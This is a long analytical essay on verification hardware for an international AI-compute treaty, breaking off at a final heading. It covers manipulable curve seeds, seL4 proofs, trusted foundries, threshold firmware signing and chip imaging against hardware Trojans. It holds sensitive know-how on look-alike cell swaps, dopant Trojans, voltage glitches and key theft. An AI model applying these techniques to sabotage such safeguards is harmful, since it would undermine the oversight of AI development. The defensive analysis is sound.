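NIST's curves come from seeds. A hash function turns each seed into a number that determines the curve, so nobody can pick the curve directly, but a designer can try many seeds and publish only the one that gives a curve they want. To show how easy this is, Bernstein and colleagues searched for seeds that gave a number beginning with BADA55EC, as a stand-in for a weakness found in about one curve in four billion. For a curve of a common size, they found one within seven hours using 41 graphics cards. Nobody has explained where NIST's seeds came from. *Selmer-Inspired Elliptic Curve Generation* (2025), which proposes a more transparent way to generate curves, notes that the concerns persist although no break is known.

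Brainpool, a German consortium, responded to such suspicions by deriving its seeds from famous mathematical constants such as $e$, which nobody can have chosen for a hidden purpose. However, there are many famous constants, several respectable hash functions and various natural ways of combining them. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations on Brainpool's procedure yield millions of curves, and variations on a Microsoft procedure yield hundreds of thousands. Someone with a free choice among $N$ defensible designs finds at least one weak design with probability

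$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Twenty decisions with two equally defensible options each are enough to produce a million designs. If each design independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having a given weakness, the chance that at least one of the million has it is 63 per cent. A saboteur could choose that design and give the reviewers a sound reason for each of the twenty decisions.

This is a strong argument for joint design over review. The attack works only if one party controls most of the choices. If each state makes ten of the twenty decisions, a saboteur can choose among only 1,024 designs, and the chance that any of them has a one-in-a-million weakness falls to about 0.1 per cent, assuming the weak designs are scattered at random.

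For constants, the states can improve on written reasons by generating the values jointly. Each state picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers and combine them. If at least one state picked honestly, neither could have steered the result. This method can't settle design questions such as whether a chip should have a test port, so written reasons still matter for those choices.

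Brainpool also shows why a second team should repeat the derivation. When Bernstein and colleagues ran the procedure in the Brainpool standard, it produced the standard's own curves only at the largest size. A separate document published a few years later gave a procedure that did produce the standard's curves, but Bernstein and colleagues found no public mention of the mismatch. It may well have been an honest mistake, but apparently nobody had checked the derivation, even though the curves' main selling point was that anyone could check where they came from.

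### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove some properties of a device, in which case the designer's intentions don't matter. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs separate from each other. It has roughly 9,000 lines of code, and in 2009 its developers published a proof that the code does what its specification requires. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years. The proof originally assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) were correct, though later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

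Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Most of that code does things a verification device doesn't need, such as running a screen or supporting thousands of accessories. One security expert told them that an open-source hypervisor (software that isolates virtual machines from each other) with tens of thousands of lines would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing.

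Engineers can verify a chip's logic in the same way if it is small. A proof covers every possible input, so it can expose dormant triggers that testing misses. But it can't show whether the specification itself is right, as the case of Dual_EC_DRBG illustrates, or whether the finished chip matches the logic. It also misses leaks through timing or power draw unless the mathematical model includes them. Much cryptography also relies on problems that are believed, but not proven, to be hard, so a proof can't rule out that one intelligence service knows a shortcut.

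Two open designs could provide part of a guarantee processor. OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Google and several partners announced it in 2019, and commercial production began in early 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chipmakers build into larger processors. Both act as a root of trust, meaning they check the first software a device loads. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might use such designs directly, and that governments or philanthropists could easily add to the limited resources behind them.

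For China, though, both would be existing designs largely from American companies, so it would have to take the review route. Reading the files isn't enough either. Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector must confirm that the open block does its job in the finished chip and isn't a decoy beside the circuit that has control.

### Trusting the design software

Even a proved design needs software to turn it into a program or a chip. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into one particular program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it also inserts the code that does this, so the source code of both programs looks clean. One defence is to rebuild the compiler using an unrelated second compiler and check that the results match bit for bit.

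That check is harder for chips. Baker and colleagues point out that design software may not give the same output twice, because its makers optimise it for speed, so two honest runs could produce different layouts. They also note that work on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The alternative is to extract the circuit from the layout file and use another vendor's software to prove that the circuit is equivalent to the agreed logic. Both methods are much more practical for a small security chip than for an AI accelerator.

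Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the world's chip-design software, and in 2025 the US government restricted their sales to China for several weeks. A Chinese team would have reason to insist on repeating the check with Chinese software.

As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the processor's logic on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit engineers configure after manufacture. The public can audit the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. Engineers can also switch between equivalent configurations, so that someone who tampers with the blank chip doesn't know where the important logic will be. The two states would still have to trust the software that produces the configuration.

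### Why enclosures resist proof

No comparable proof exists for a casing, because it would have to cover everything an attacker might do with drills, lasers, acids, X-rays and tools that don't exist yet. Existing products offer little to review. Petrie and Aarne report that makers of enclosures with the highest American security rating disclose little about how their products resist tampering, probably because hardware security often depends on obscurity and favours attackers more than cryptography does. Those enclosures are also designed for cryptographic processors, and one for AI chips would have to let out far more heat.

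One possible design has a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. The device computes its secret key from the exact electrical properties of the mesh, so anyone who drills through it destroys the key. This needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks. The enclosure may therefore also need active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

Suppose one side's engineers propose wires a tenth of a millimetre apart. Whether that is close enough depends on the finest drill anyone has. A state with a finer drill than its partner knows about can ask for a tighter mesh and refuse to say why, as IBM did with its tables, or it can accept the proposed spacing and keep a way into the device. Its written reason for accepting would look sound, because the published evidence would support it. Joint tests on many prototypes would help, but each side would have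 to decide whether to bring its best tools.

### Which parts to design jointly

The enclosure needs joint design most, because no existing product comes with enough documentation for a serious review. Its security can't depend on keeping the design secret, since the host's engineers will have helped to design it. For the software, firmware and logic, Aarne and Petrie would consider adapting existing designs. That seems right for a processor core or a small operating system, where a proof can replace much of the trust in whoever wrote it.

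It seems too generous for the specification, though. The constants, the source of random numbers and the rules for keys and updates are a small part of the design, but they could be manipulated in the way that Bernstein and colleagues described, and a proof would take them as given. The update rules are especially sensitive. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to accept an update only when enough of the agreed parties authorise it, and they allow for updates that change the rules for later updates. One badly drafted clause could let a single state replace all the firmware that the others had reviewed. States could write these parts jointly at modest cost, even if they then used an existing open processor design.

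## Manufacturing under joint supervision, compared with ordinary procurement

Once both states have signed a hash of the frozen design, someone has to make devices that match the design and deliver them to a data centre unaltered. The states could order from a commercial supplier, rely on one government's scheme for trusted military chips, or supervise the manufacture together.

| Stage | Commercial purchase | National trusted supplier | Joint manufacture |
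|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | The maker keeps them secret | One government or its contractor approves them | Both states hold the frozen design |
| Masks | The foundry picks a mask shop | An accredited mask shop makes them | Both states compare them with the design and seal them |
| Fabrication | Staff answer to the company | Staff hold one government's security clearance | Machines run only the agreed design, and both states watch |
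| Testing | The maker looks for faulty chips | An accredited firm does the same | Laboratories independent of the maker test randomly assigned chips |
| Device keys | The maker often installs them | The supplier or its government controls them | Each device makes its own, and both states record the public half |
| Shipping | An ordinary carrier | A documented chain of custody | Sealed packages, with random allocation to customers |
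| Installation | The buyer's technicians | Technicians whom one government trusts | Both states check seals and identities |
| Firmware updates | The maker signs alone | One government or its supplier signs | Both states must sign |

The one advantage of commercial purchase is that it can hide which units an inspector will use. If the inspector buys ordinary power meters from a dozen shops, a saboteur would have to alter the whole product line. But a hashing tap or a guarantee processor would be custom-made, and its maker would know where every unit was going.

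### The US Trusted Foundry Program

The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 because of worries about foreign chip factories. The year before, Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes two problems with the chip supply. Manufacturing had largely moved to Asia, which gave adversaries more chances to insert malicious code or steal designs. The armed forces also wanted small numbers of unusual chips for decades at a time, and manufacturers of consumer electronics had little interest in such orders.

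The programme began as a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could supply trusted leading-edge chips. In 2006 the Pentagon opened it to makers of older types of chip. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, now accredits firms for design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. The defence industry association NDIA (2024) lists what accredited firms need, including cleared premises and staff, a chain-of-custody plan, and internal and external audits. Pentagon rules require an accredited supplier for any chip custom-made for a particular military use.

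By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, 16 of which could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that customers rarely used any except IBM, because the others lacked its newest processes. In July 2015, IBM completed the transfer of its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. GAO found no near-term alternative. The Pentagon's strategy had dealt with sabotage and theft of secrets but not with dependence on one supplier. According to the Potomac Institute, a government review of the sale led to a new American subsidiary with a special security agreement.

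The programme also fell behind commercial technology. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser processes. Accounts differ on how old the trusted process was. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) put the limit at 32 nanometres, while the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 90 nanometres for about 2018. Commercial foundries were then selling chips at 10 nanometres or less. DMEA has since accredited a newer GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, and the company has won a third ten-year contract.

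The Pentagon has been developing an alternative called quantifiable assurance, which would send designs through ordinary commercial plants without cleared staff and rely on evidence about the chips. In 2023 an independent panel of 27 experts reviewed the method (Aviation Today, *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain*, 2023). The review, which the Department of the Air Force published, records the Pentagon's position that it could not plan a transition until the new method had been proved at least as protective as the old one. The method matters for a treaty because rival states could in principle share evidence about a chip, but not a security clearance.

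The existing programme gives assurance to only one state. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by assessing the integrity of the people and processes involved, and the United States does the assessing. A Chinese inspector would see an employee's American security clearance as evidence of ties to the American government, and the NSA's part in the programme as a reason to reject the chips. DMEA also expects trusted sources to protect chips from unauthorised reverse engineering and from attempts to evaluate their vulnerabilities, both of which a treaty partner would need to do.

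### Supervising a joint production line

Aarne and Petrie would replace one government's judgement with oversight by an international body, by each major member state separately, or by both. Where feasible, manufacturing equipment would make only the agreed guarantee processor, and the international body's representative would have to authorise any other design. This lock would stop an operator from running an altered version at night. It has to cover the machines' settings as well as the masks, since someone could weaken a transistor by changing the dose of impurities. A locked machine would still print any alteration in the mask itself on every wafer, so both states need to check the masks before sealing them.

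Every participating facility would have cameras and strict access controls, and each major bloc would keep representatives on site, perhaps one at a time. These representatives could catch an employee swapping wafers or opening a sealed cabinet. They would also watch each other, so bribing one would not be enough. But one person can't follow hundreds of machines, and a representative without chipmaking experience would miss a lot.

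Background checks are meant to catch insiders whom an intelligence service has placed in the plant. They work best on people whose past can be traced. But a service can recruit an employee after the check, and a state may not want its rival investigating its citizens.

After fabrication, a party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor automatically. This prevents a dishonest maker from approving its own altered chips, provided the alteration changes something the test measures. To stop the maker from bribing one laboratory and sending the bad chips there, the scheme assigns chips to laboratories at random. This protects better when each chip is sent separately. If one of two laboratories is corrupt, the chance that ten altered chips all reach it is 1 in 1,024 when they travel separately, compared with 1 in 2 when they travel in one box.

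Chips and finished devices would move between sites in tamper-evident packaging to guard against theft and substitution with look-alikes. A small random sample would be examined much more thoroughly, including by imaging. Customers would then receive randomly selected devices, so that a state that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. The states could make these random selections jointly, using the same exchange of hashed random numbers that they used for the design's constants, so that no single party could control the results.

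Finally, Aarne and Petrie propose inviting attacks. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices, and anyone could study the published oversight procedures and earn a reward for finding a gap. Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to subvert the production line, with a reward for success. As with the design, keeping the procedures secret would protect them only from outsiders.

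### Whether production would still be the weakest link

An attacker would have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing, add the backdoor to particular batches, rig the random draw so that those batches went to a corrupt laboratory, and then get past the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie conclude that, even if the scheme were implemented imperfectly, some other attack would probably be easier. They base this on reasoning and report no trial of such a production line, and their argument has several weak points.

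Layered security assumes that the layers are largely independent. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of five independent layers, the chance of getting past all of them is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But the locks, cameras, access records and random draws may all run on one computer network. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a single break-in to that network defeats every layer, the attacker's overall chance is at least 5 per cent, however good each layer is. Running the layers on separate networks built by different states would help more than adding a sixth layer to the same network.

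The number of altered devices matters too. Breaking a limit on AI development would take many of them, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may take only one. Random allocation is much weaker against that attack. Suppose a state smuggles ten altered devices into the supply and its companies receive 30 per cent of all devices. The chance that they get at least one of the ten is

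$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97.$$

The state needn't know which devices these are if it can send the secret trigger to all of them.

Whether production is the weakest link also depends on how difficult other attacks are. If the casings are easy to open, a cheating host has no need to corrupt a factory, so production may not be the weakest link even if it is not very secure. A better casing would make the factory a more attractive target.

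Authorised attacks could slowly supply some of the missing evidence. If 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That figure would apply only to the kinds of attack the teams had tried, which might not include their best. The Pentagon's difficulty in comparing its two schemes suggests that measuring such protection is hard even for a single government. The joint scheme would still be much harder to subvert than the unsupervised plants used in ordinary procurement.

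### Why a perfect chip can fail

A guarantee processor is worthless if the wrong party holds its keys, even when it matches the agreed design exactly. Each device has a secret device key that it uses to sign statements about the AI chip. The states have firmware keys that they use to approve the software the device runs.

A host with a copy of a device's key could use a laptop to sign a false statement that a training run stayed below the agreed limit, and the statement would pass the inspector's check. An inspector with a copy could forge a statement that the run exceeded the limit. Taking the chip apart would not reveal either forgery, because the chip itself would be unaltered.

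In February 2015 the *Intercept* reported such a theft, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. American and British intelligence had reportedly stolen encryption keys for mobile-phone SIM cards from the manufacturer Gemalto. Gemalto said the agencies had probably broken into its office networks in 2010 and 2011 but denied that this could have led to a massive theft of keys. The agencies reportedly collected the keys on their way from Gemalto to the phone companies, so they did not have to alter any cards.

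The safest device key is therefore one that never leaves the device. After assembly, the device could compute the key from a random-number generator or from the electrical properties of its casing. It would release only the matching public key, which others use to check signatures. If the states don't fully trust the generator, each can feed in its own secret random number. Neither could then predict the key without learning the other's number.

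Both states also need to be present when the device's public key is recorded. Otherwise one state could register a key that belongs to a program imitating the device on an ordinary computer. The two states could send the sealed device a fresh random number, watch it return a signature, and jointly sign a record that links the public key to the device's serial number.

Firmware keys, by contrast, let the device check who signed an update. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, workers put the approving states' public keys into the device during assembly. Anyone who could sign an update alone could add a backdoor or make the device certify false statements. The signature check also needs physical protection. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, which can make a false one pass. Repeating the check is a common defence.

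### Preventing one state from issuing an update

The device can demand signatures from at least $k$ of $n$ authorised signers. In Petrie and Aarne's outline, it computes a hash of the new firmware, ignores unknown and duplicate signers, and counts the valid signatures that remain. A state that controls $v$ of the $n$ signatures can issue an update alone if $v \geq k$. It can block one if $v > n-k$, because the others then have fewer than $k$ left. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed for a veto at $n-k$, which is one too few.)

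If two states hold one key each, the obvious rule is to require both keys to sign every update. Neither state can then act alone, but if either loses its key, nobody can ever update the devices again. Giving each state three keys protects against loss, but if the devices accept any four of the six, a state could use its own three and steal just one from the other side. If the devices instead require two signatures from each state, one stolen key is no longer enough, and each state can still lose a key. Petrie and Aarne allow for rules of this kind.

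To know what it is approving, each state should compile the published source code itself and sign only if the result matches the proposed update bit for bit. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, provides a public precedent for shared control. It holds regular ceremonies at which at least three of seven volunteers from several countries must help to unlock its master signing key. But ICANN owns the equipment and keeps it in the United States, so hostile states would want their keys in separate places under their own guard.

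A state that can block firmware updates can also use that power to do harm. Firmware that expires prevents anyone from avoiding new rules by keeping old software, but every device locks if the states fail to agree on the next update. A state that had secretly found a way to bypass its own devices could refuse to sign the update and shut down only its rival's chips.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting fewer signers, perhaps just one, extend the life of the current version. But after everyone has agreed to stricter firmware, one state could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder but bring back some of the blocking power. The states could also keep each firmware key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. Aarne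 and Petrie leave the details to further research.

If somebody steals a device key, the inspector can add it to a list of revoked keys and stop accepting its signatures. Revoking a firmware key is harder, because every device in the field has to be updated to reject it. The states can send an update with a new list of signers, as long as enough uncompromised keys remain to approve it. The devices must then block earlier firmware, or the thief could reinstall a version that still accepts the stolen key. A disconnected device won't receive the new list, but its old firmware will expire. If the firmware has a three-month lifetime, the device can accept the stolen key for at most three months, unless the thief can also sign an extension.

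Nobody can revoke a signer's key if the device stores its list of signers in circuitry that cannot be rewritten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposed AI chip whose security blocks keep public keys in memory defined by the masks used to make the chip. This prevents anyone from quietly substituting a key later, but a stolen key stays valid for as long as the chip works.

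### Choosing a plant and a process

Verification chips don't always need the newest manufacturing process. Some national security chips use very old ones. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, received its trusted foundry accreditation for a 350-nanometre process. In July 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced a $16 million investment to qualify a 45-nanometre process.

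A rough calculation suggests that an old chipmaking process could handle the hashing in a network tap. A simple circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 processes about one byte per clock cycle. At 500 million cycles per second, 200 copies working on separate packets could hash 100 gigabytes per second. They would need a few million logic gates, which fit easily on a small 65-nanometre chip. The fastest network ports are harder to build on such a process, so the tap might need separate port chips. The states would then have to trust or supervise those chips too.

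A guarantee processor is more demanding. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, though they say less could work. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so a proportional share is about 1.1 billion. Intel was selling 45-nanometre processors with twice that many in 2010, so the transistors would fit, but they would run slower and use more power than Blackwell's. If the processor also has to encrypt all traffic at 800 gigabits per second or more, as Petrie and Aarne would ideally like, an old process looks much less suitable.

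With an older manufacturing process, the parties can choose from plants in more countries and from more equipment makers, including Chinese companies for many steps. The chip's larger features are easier to image afterwards, but they are also easier for an attacker to probe, so the casing has to provide more of the protection. Making the guarantee processor as a separate chip also leaves a chance for someone to divert AI chips before it is attached. Building the processor into the AI chip avoids this, because the same masks print both.

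Volume affects whether the parties need a whole plant. If they wanted five million small security chips a year, each 25 square millimetres, fewer than 2,000 wafers would be enough, before allowing for faulty chips, because a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 2,700 of them. A large plant can start tens of thousands of wafers a month, so one dedicated to these chips would stand idle most of the time. Five million guarantee processors of 300 square millimetres each would need about 25,000 wafers, which is still only roughly a month's work for a large plant.

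Sharing a commercial plant would be cheaper, and Aviation Today describes the Trusted Foundry as an overlay on GlobalFoundries' commercial production. But sharing conflicts with locking the machines. If the same equipment makes both car chips and verification chips, representatives have to authorise each switch between them and check that nobody has left anything behind. A compromise would be to reserve for verification chips the machines that perform the most sensitive steps, such as printing the circuit pattern and adding impurities, and to share the rest under supervision.

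Wherever the plant is built, it will be subject to some government's laws and police. If it is in one of the two rival states, that state can delay the other's inspectors, pressure local staff or seize the building in a crisis. Building it in a third country with experience of older processes, such as Singapore, would reduce that risk. Crypto AG shows why a neutral location is not enough, but here both states would have their own people inside the plant. The agreement would need to guarantee them access at any hour and cover a change of ownership, since a single corporate sale unsettled the American programme.

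Keeping the keys away from the plant limits the damage if a government seizes it. That government could make more devices from the agreed masks, but it could not sign their firmware by itself or get the other state to record their public keys.

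## Checking finished devices by imaging and random sampling

Supervisors can miss things, so the states also need evidence from the finished devices. To check whether a chip contains the agreed circuit, an examiner must compare the chip with its claimed layout, the file that gives the shape and position of everything on every layer. The examiner must also compare that layout with the claimed design, the logic that both states' engineers reviewed.

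A chip can pass either comparison and fail the other. If somebody altered a mask, the chip will differ from a correct layout. Tampered design software may put a hidden function in the layout itself, and the chip will then match that layout exactly.

States that design a chip together will have checked the layout against the logic before freezing the design, so they only need to compare the finished devices with the layout. With a purchased chip, the examiner usually has no layout and must recover the circuit from pictures. This process, called circuit extraction, involves photographing every layer, tracing the wires, recognising each logic gate and assembling a complete list of gates and connections. The examiner then compares this list with the design code. Baker and colleagues describe this last step, comparing a scanned layout with the design code, as an open research challenge. One difficulty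 is that a misread connection looks just like an alteration, and a large chip has many millions of connections.

*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, treats getting a trustworthy reference as a separate problem from inspecting the chip. Joint design solves the reference problem in advance, which is a good reason to prefer it even when an existing chip seems adequate.

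### What electrical tests miss

A factory tests its chips by feeding them patterns of signals and checking the outputs. This works well for manufacturing faults, which occur at random and usually make the chip malfunction, but much less well for hidden functions that wait for a trigger. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a hardware Trojan can escape any realistic amount of functional testing if its trigger is rare enough.

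Some deliberate changes never produce a wrong output. A chip that leaks its secret key through small variations in power draw still computes every signature correctly. A random-number generator whose output somebody can predict may still pass statistical tests for randomness. Testers can also look for anomalies in power draw, but normal differences between chips can easily hide the effect of a hundred extra gates on a chip with a million.

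Electrical tests are still worth doing because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, so examiners can run them on every device. For the small random sample that gets closer attention, Aarne and Petrie propose starting with extensive tests that include fuzzing (feeding a device large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs). The examiners would then tamper with the device to see whether it disables itself, and finally image the chip.

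### How examiners image a chip

In delayering, a technician opens the package and grinds or etches away the chip one layer at a time. A scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show much finer detail than light can, photographs each layer. Software stitches thousands of pictures together and lines them up with the layout. A modern chip may have ten or more layers of wiring, and polishing a layer unevenly permanently destroys part of it.

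Examiners who already have a chip's layout can save work by checking only the bottom layer, which contains the standard cells. These are small ready-made blocks, such as logic gates, from a library for the chosen manufacturing process. Technicians can mill and dissolve the silicon from the back of the chip and photograph the undersides of all the cells. The photographs show which cells are present but not how the wiring above connects them, so this check alone could miss a change in the connections.

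Both methods destroy the chip. Dorschel and colleagues mention two ways of avoiding this, but neither is practical yet for checking every device in detail. X-ray tomography at sufficient resolution has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is too coarse. The states therefore have to destroy some devices to image them at this level of detail, and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

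### The Red Team vs. Blue Team experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) reports the best public test of such an inspection. Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for unauthorised changes in four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and already had finished copies. The team couldn't alter those copies, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

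In each file, Moos replaced four working cells with empty filler cells, so that the chip appeared to contain added cells, and gave six others the wrong type, so that the chip appeared to contain replacements. He chose the positions at random. His colleagues then had to find the 40 changes across all the files, among 3.4 million cells, without knowing what or where they were.

The researchers photographed the chips from the back, and their software cropped the image of each cell. Where the design file showed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright spots in working cells. It compared all other cells with reference images of the same cell type.

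| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all among the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six replacements are too few to give a reliable detection rate for that chip, since finding three of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 12 and 88 per cent.

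Puschner and colleagues attribute 161 of the 517 false alarms to dust or debris. On the smallest chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. There was only one false alarm per several thousand cells, but the pieces of silicon were tiny. At the 28-nanometre chip's rate for replaced cells, a 300-square-millimetre guarantee processor would produce about 107,000 false alarms. A 25-square-millimetre chip at the 65-nanometre chip's rate would produce about 80, which a few people could check in a day.

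The states would need to agree on how to investigate such alarms before anyone treats one as evidence of cheating. One test is to look at the same spot on a second chip. An altered mask would have printed the same change there, whereas dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice. If the second chip doesn't show the change, the first could still have been altered on its own, so the examiners would also have to clean the first chip and photograph it again.

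Puschner and colleagues made the usual assumption that the designer is honest and the factory is not, so their experiment tested only the comparison between chip and layout. Their changes also differed from a real attack in two ways. A hidden function with its own trigger might need dozens of altered cells, and an examiner has to find only one. If the examiner had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of ten altered cells, the chance of finding at least one would be 99.9 per cent. But a real attacker would favour changes that are hard to see instead of picking cells at random.

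### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to find out how much such an attacker could hide. They wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. To remove the effect of noise, they combined 50 examples of each cell type into one map of its vias. They then compared the maps for every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

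Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library had identical via maps, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pairs, although its closest pair scored 0.97. Sharper images of the vias cannot distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues showed in simulation that swapping look-alike cells could defeat the access controls of a small processor, though they did not manufacture one.

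Dorschel and colleagues also improved the search with software that flags a cell only if another type fits its picture better than the type named in the layout. The software found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three that the first team had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, these false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias. The researchers therefore suggest using the old and new methods together.

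The perfect score doesn't mean the new method would catch a skilled attacker, because Moos had not chosen look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues tested look-alike pairs separately, their method still could not reliably tell the identical ones apart.

Designers can largely solve this problem before production. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine cell types that made up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. The resulting chip was only 0.013 per cent larger and used only 0.022 per cent more power. A factory could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Two states that design a chip together can adopt this rule before they freeze the layout, but a state that buys a finished chip cannot.

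The states could also compare cell libraries before choosing a plant. Dorschel and colleagues cite earlier work that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library, though many cells looked similar. They expect this similarity to become a bigger problem with newer processes. Their own evidence is limited to four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. Still, their expectation is another reason to make verification chips on an older process.

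### Changes once thought invisible

A transistor's behaviour also depends on impurities in the silicon, known as dopants. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing only the dopants could subvert a circuit without altering its visible pattern. It seemed, therefore, that imaging could not detect such changes.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could reveal dopant-level circuits. On a specially made chip, areas with different dopants appeared lighter or darker because they responded differently to the electron beam.

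That showed such changes can be visible, but not whether examiners could find one on a whole chip without knowing where to look. Dorschel and colleagues think dopant-sensitive imaging could also separate some of the look-alike cells. They expect good images of an entire chip to be expensive and difficult to produce, so they would reserve the method for cases that justify the cost.

Ilhan and colleagues found no single countermeasure sufficient, which Cankaya and colleagues take to apply to a highly capable adversary. Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose subversion would do the most harm. Verification chips would surely be among them. Ilhan and colleagues also favour having neutral authorities do the checking, but rival states would doubt a neutral laboratory for the same reasons they would doubt a neutral supplier.

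### How many altered devices a sample would catch

Suppose that $n$ altered devices are in circulation. Each device has a probability $p$ of being in the sample, and an examiner who tests an altered device recognises the change with probability $d$. The chance of catching any particular altered device is therefore $pd$, and the chance of missing it is $1-pd$. If the devices are independent of each other, the chance of missing all of them is $(1-pd)^n$. The chance of catching at least one is

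$$1-(1-pd)^n.$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one finished device in a thousand. Assuming perfect detection ($d=1$), they correctly calculate a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. A footnote in their paper mislabels $1-(1-p)^n$, the probability that at least one altered device is sampled, as the probability that none is. The probability that none is sampled is $(1-p)^n$, or 37 per cent in their example.

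The table gives the chance of catching at least one altered device when detection is perfect.

| Altered devices | 1 in 1,000 sampled | 1 in 100 sampled | 1 in 10 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore protects against mass subversion. A state that wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of altered devices, and if one device in a thousand is sampled, altering 3,000 carries about a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Stealing a model may take only one altered device, which carries a one in a thousand chance of exposure. Even with ten altered devices the chance is only about one in a hundred, so by the rule for deterrence given earlier, the risk is worth taking unless exposure would do the state about a hundred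 times as much harm as the good it hopes to gain.

Factories process whole wafers, which helps the examiners a little. If an attacker altered one wafer and released all of its roughly 2,700 small security chips, the examiners would have about a 93 per cent chance of discovering it. But the attacker could throw away all but ten, which would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Sampling more devices doesn't solve this at a reasonable price, since even destroying a tenth of all production would catch a lone altered device only one time in ten.

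For a large fleet, the examiners' chance of finding an altered device depends mainly on the share of devices that are altered and the number of samples. If 1 per cent are altered, about 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the fleet has half a million devices or five million. If 0.1 per cent are altered, examiners need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

Imaging 3,000 chips would take a lot of microscope time at the speeds in the Bochum experiment. The 65-nanometre chip took about 12 hours per square millimetre, so a security chip of 25 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for 13 days. Sampling one in a thousand from five million such chips a year would keep nearly 180 microscopes running all year. That figure covers only images taken from the back of the chip. A 300-square-millimetre processor made at 28 nanometres would occupy one microscope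 for about 15 months.

Microscopes built for chip inspection should do better than those in a university laboratory. Aarne and Petrie would also allow the examiners to image only some of the sampled devices. This saves time, but the chance of finding changes that other tests can't detect then depends on how many chips are imaged. If 3,000 of the five million chips were altered and the examiners imaged 300, they would have only a 16 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

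### When the same change escapes every time

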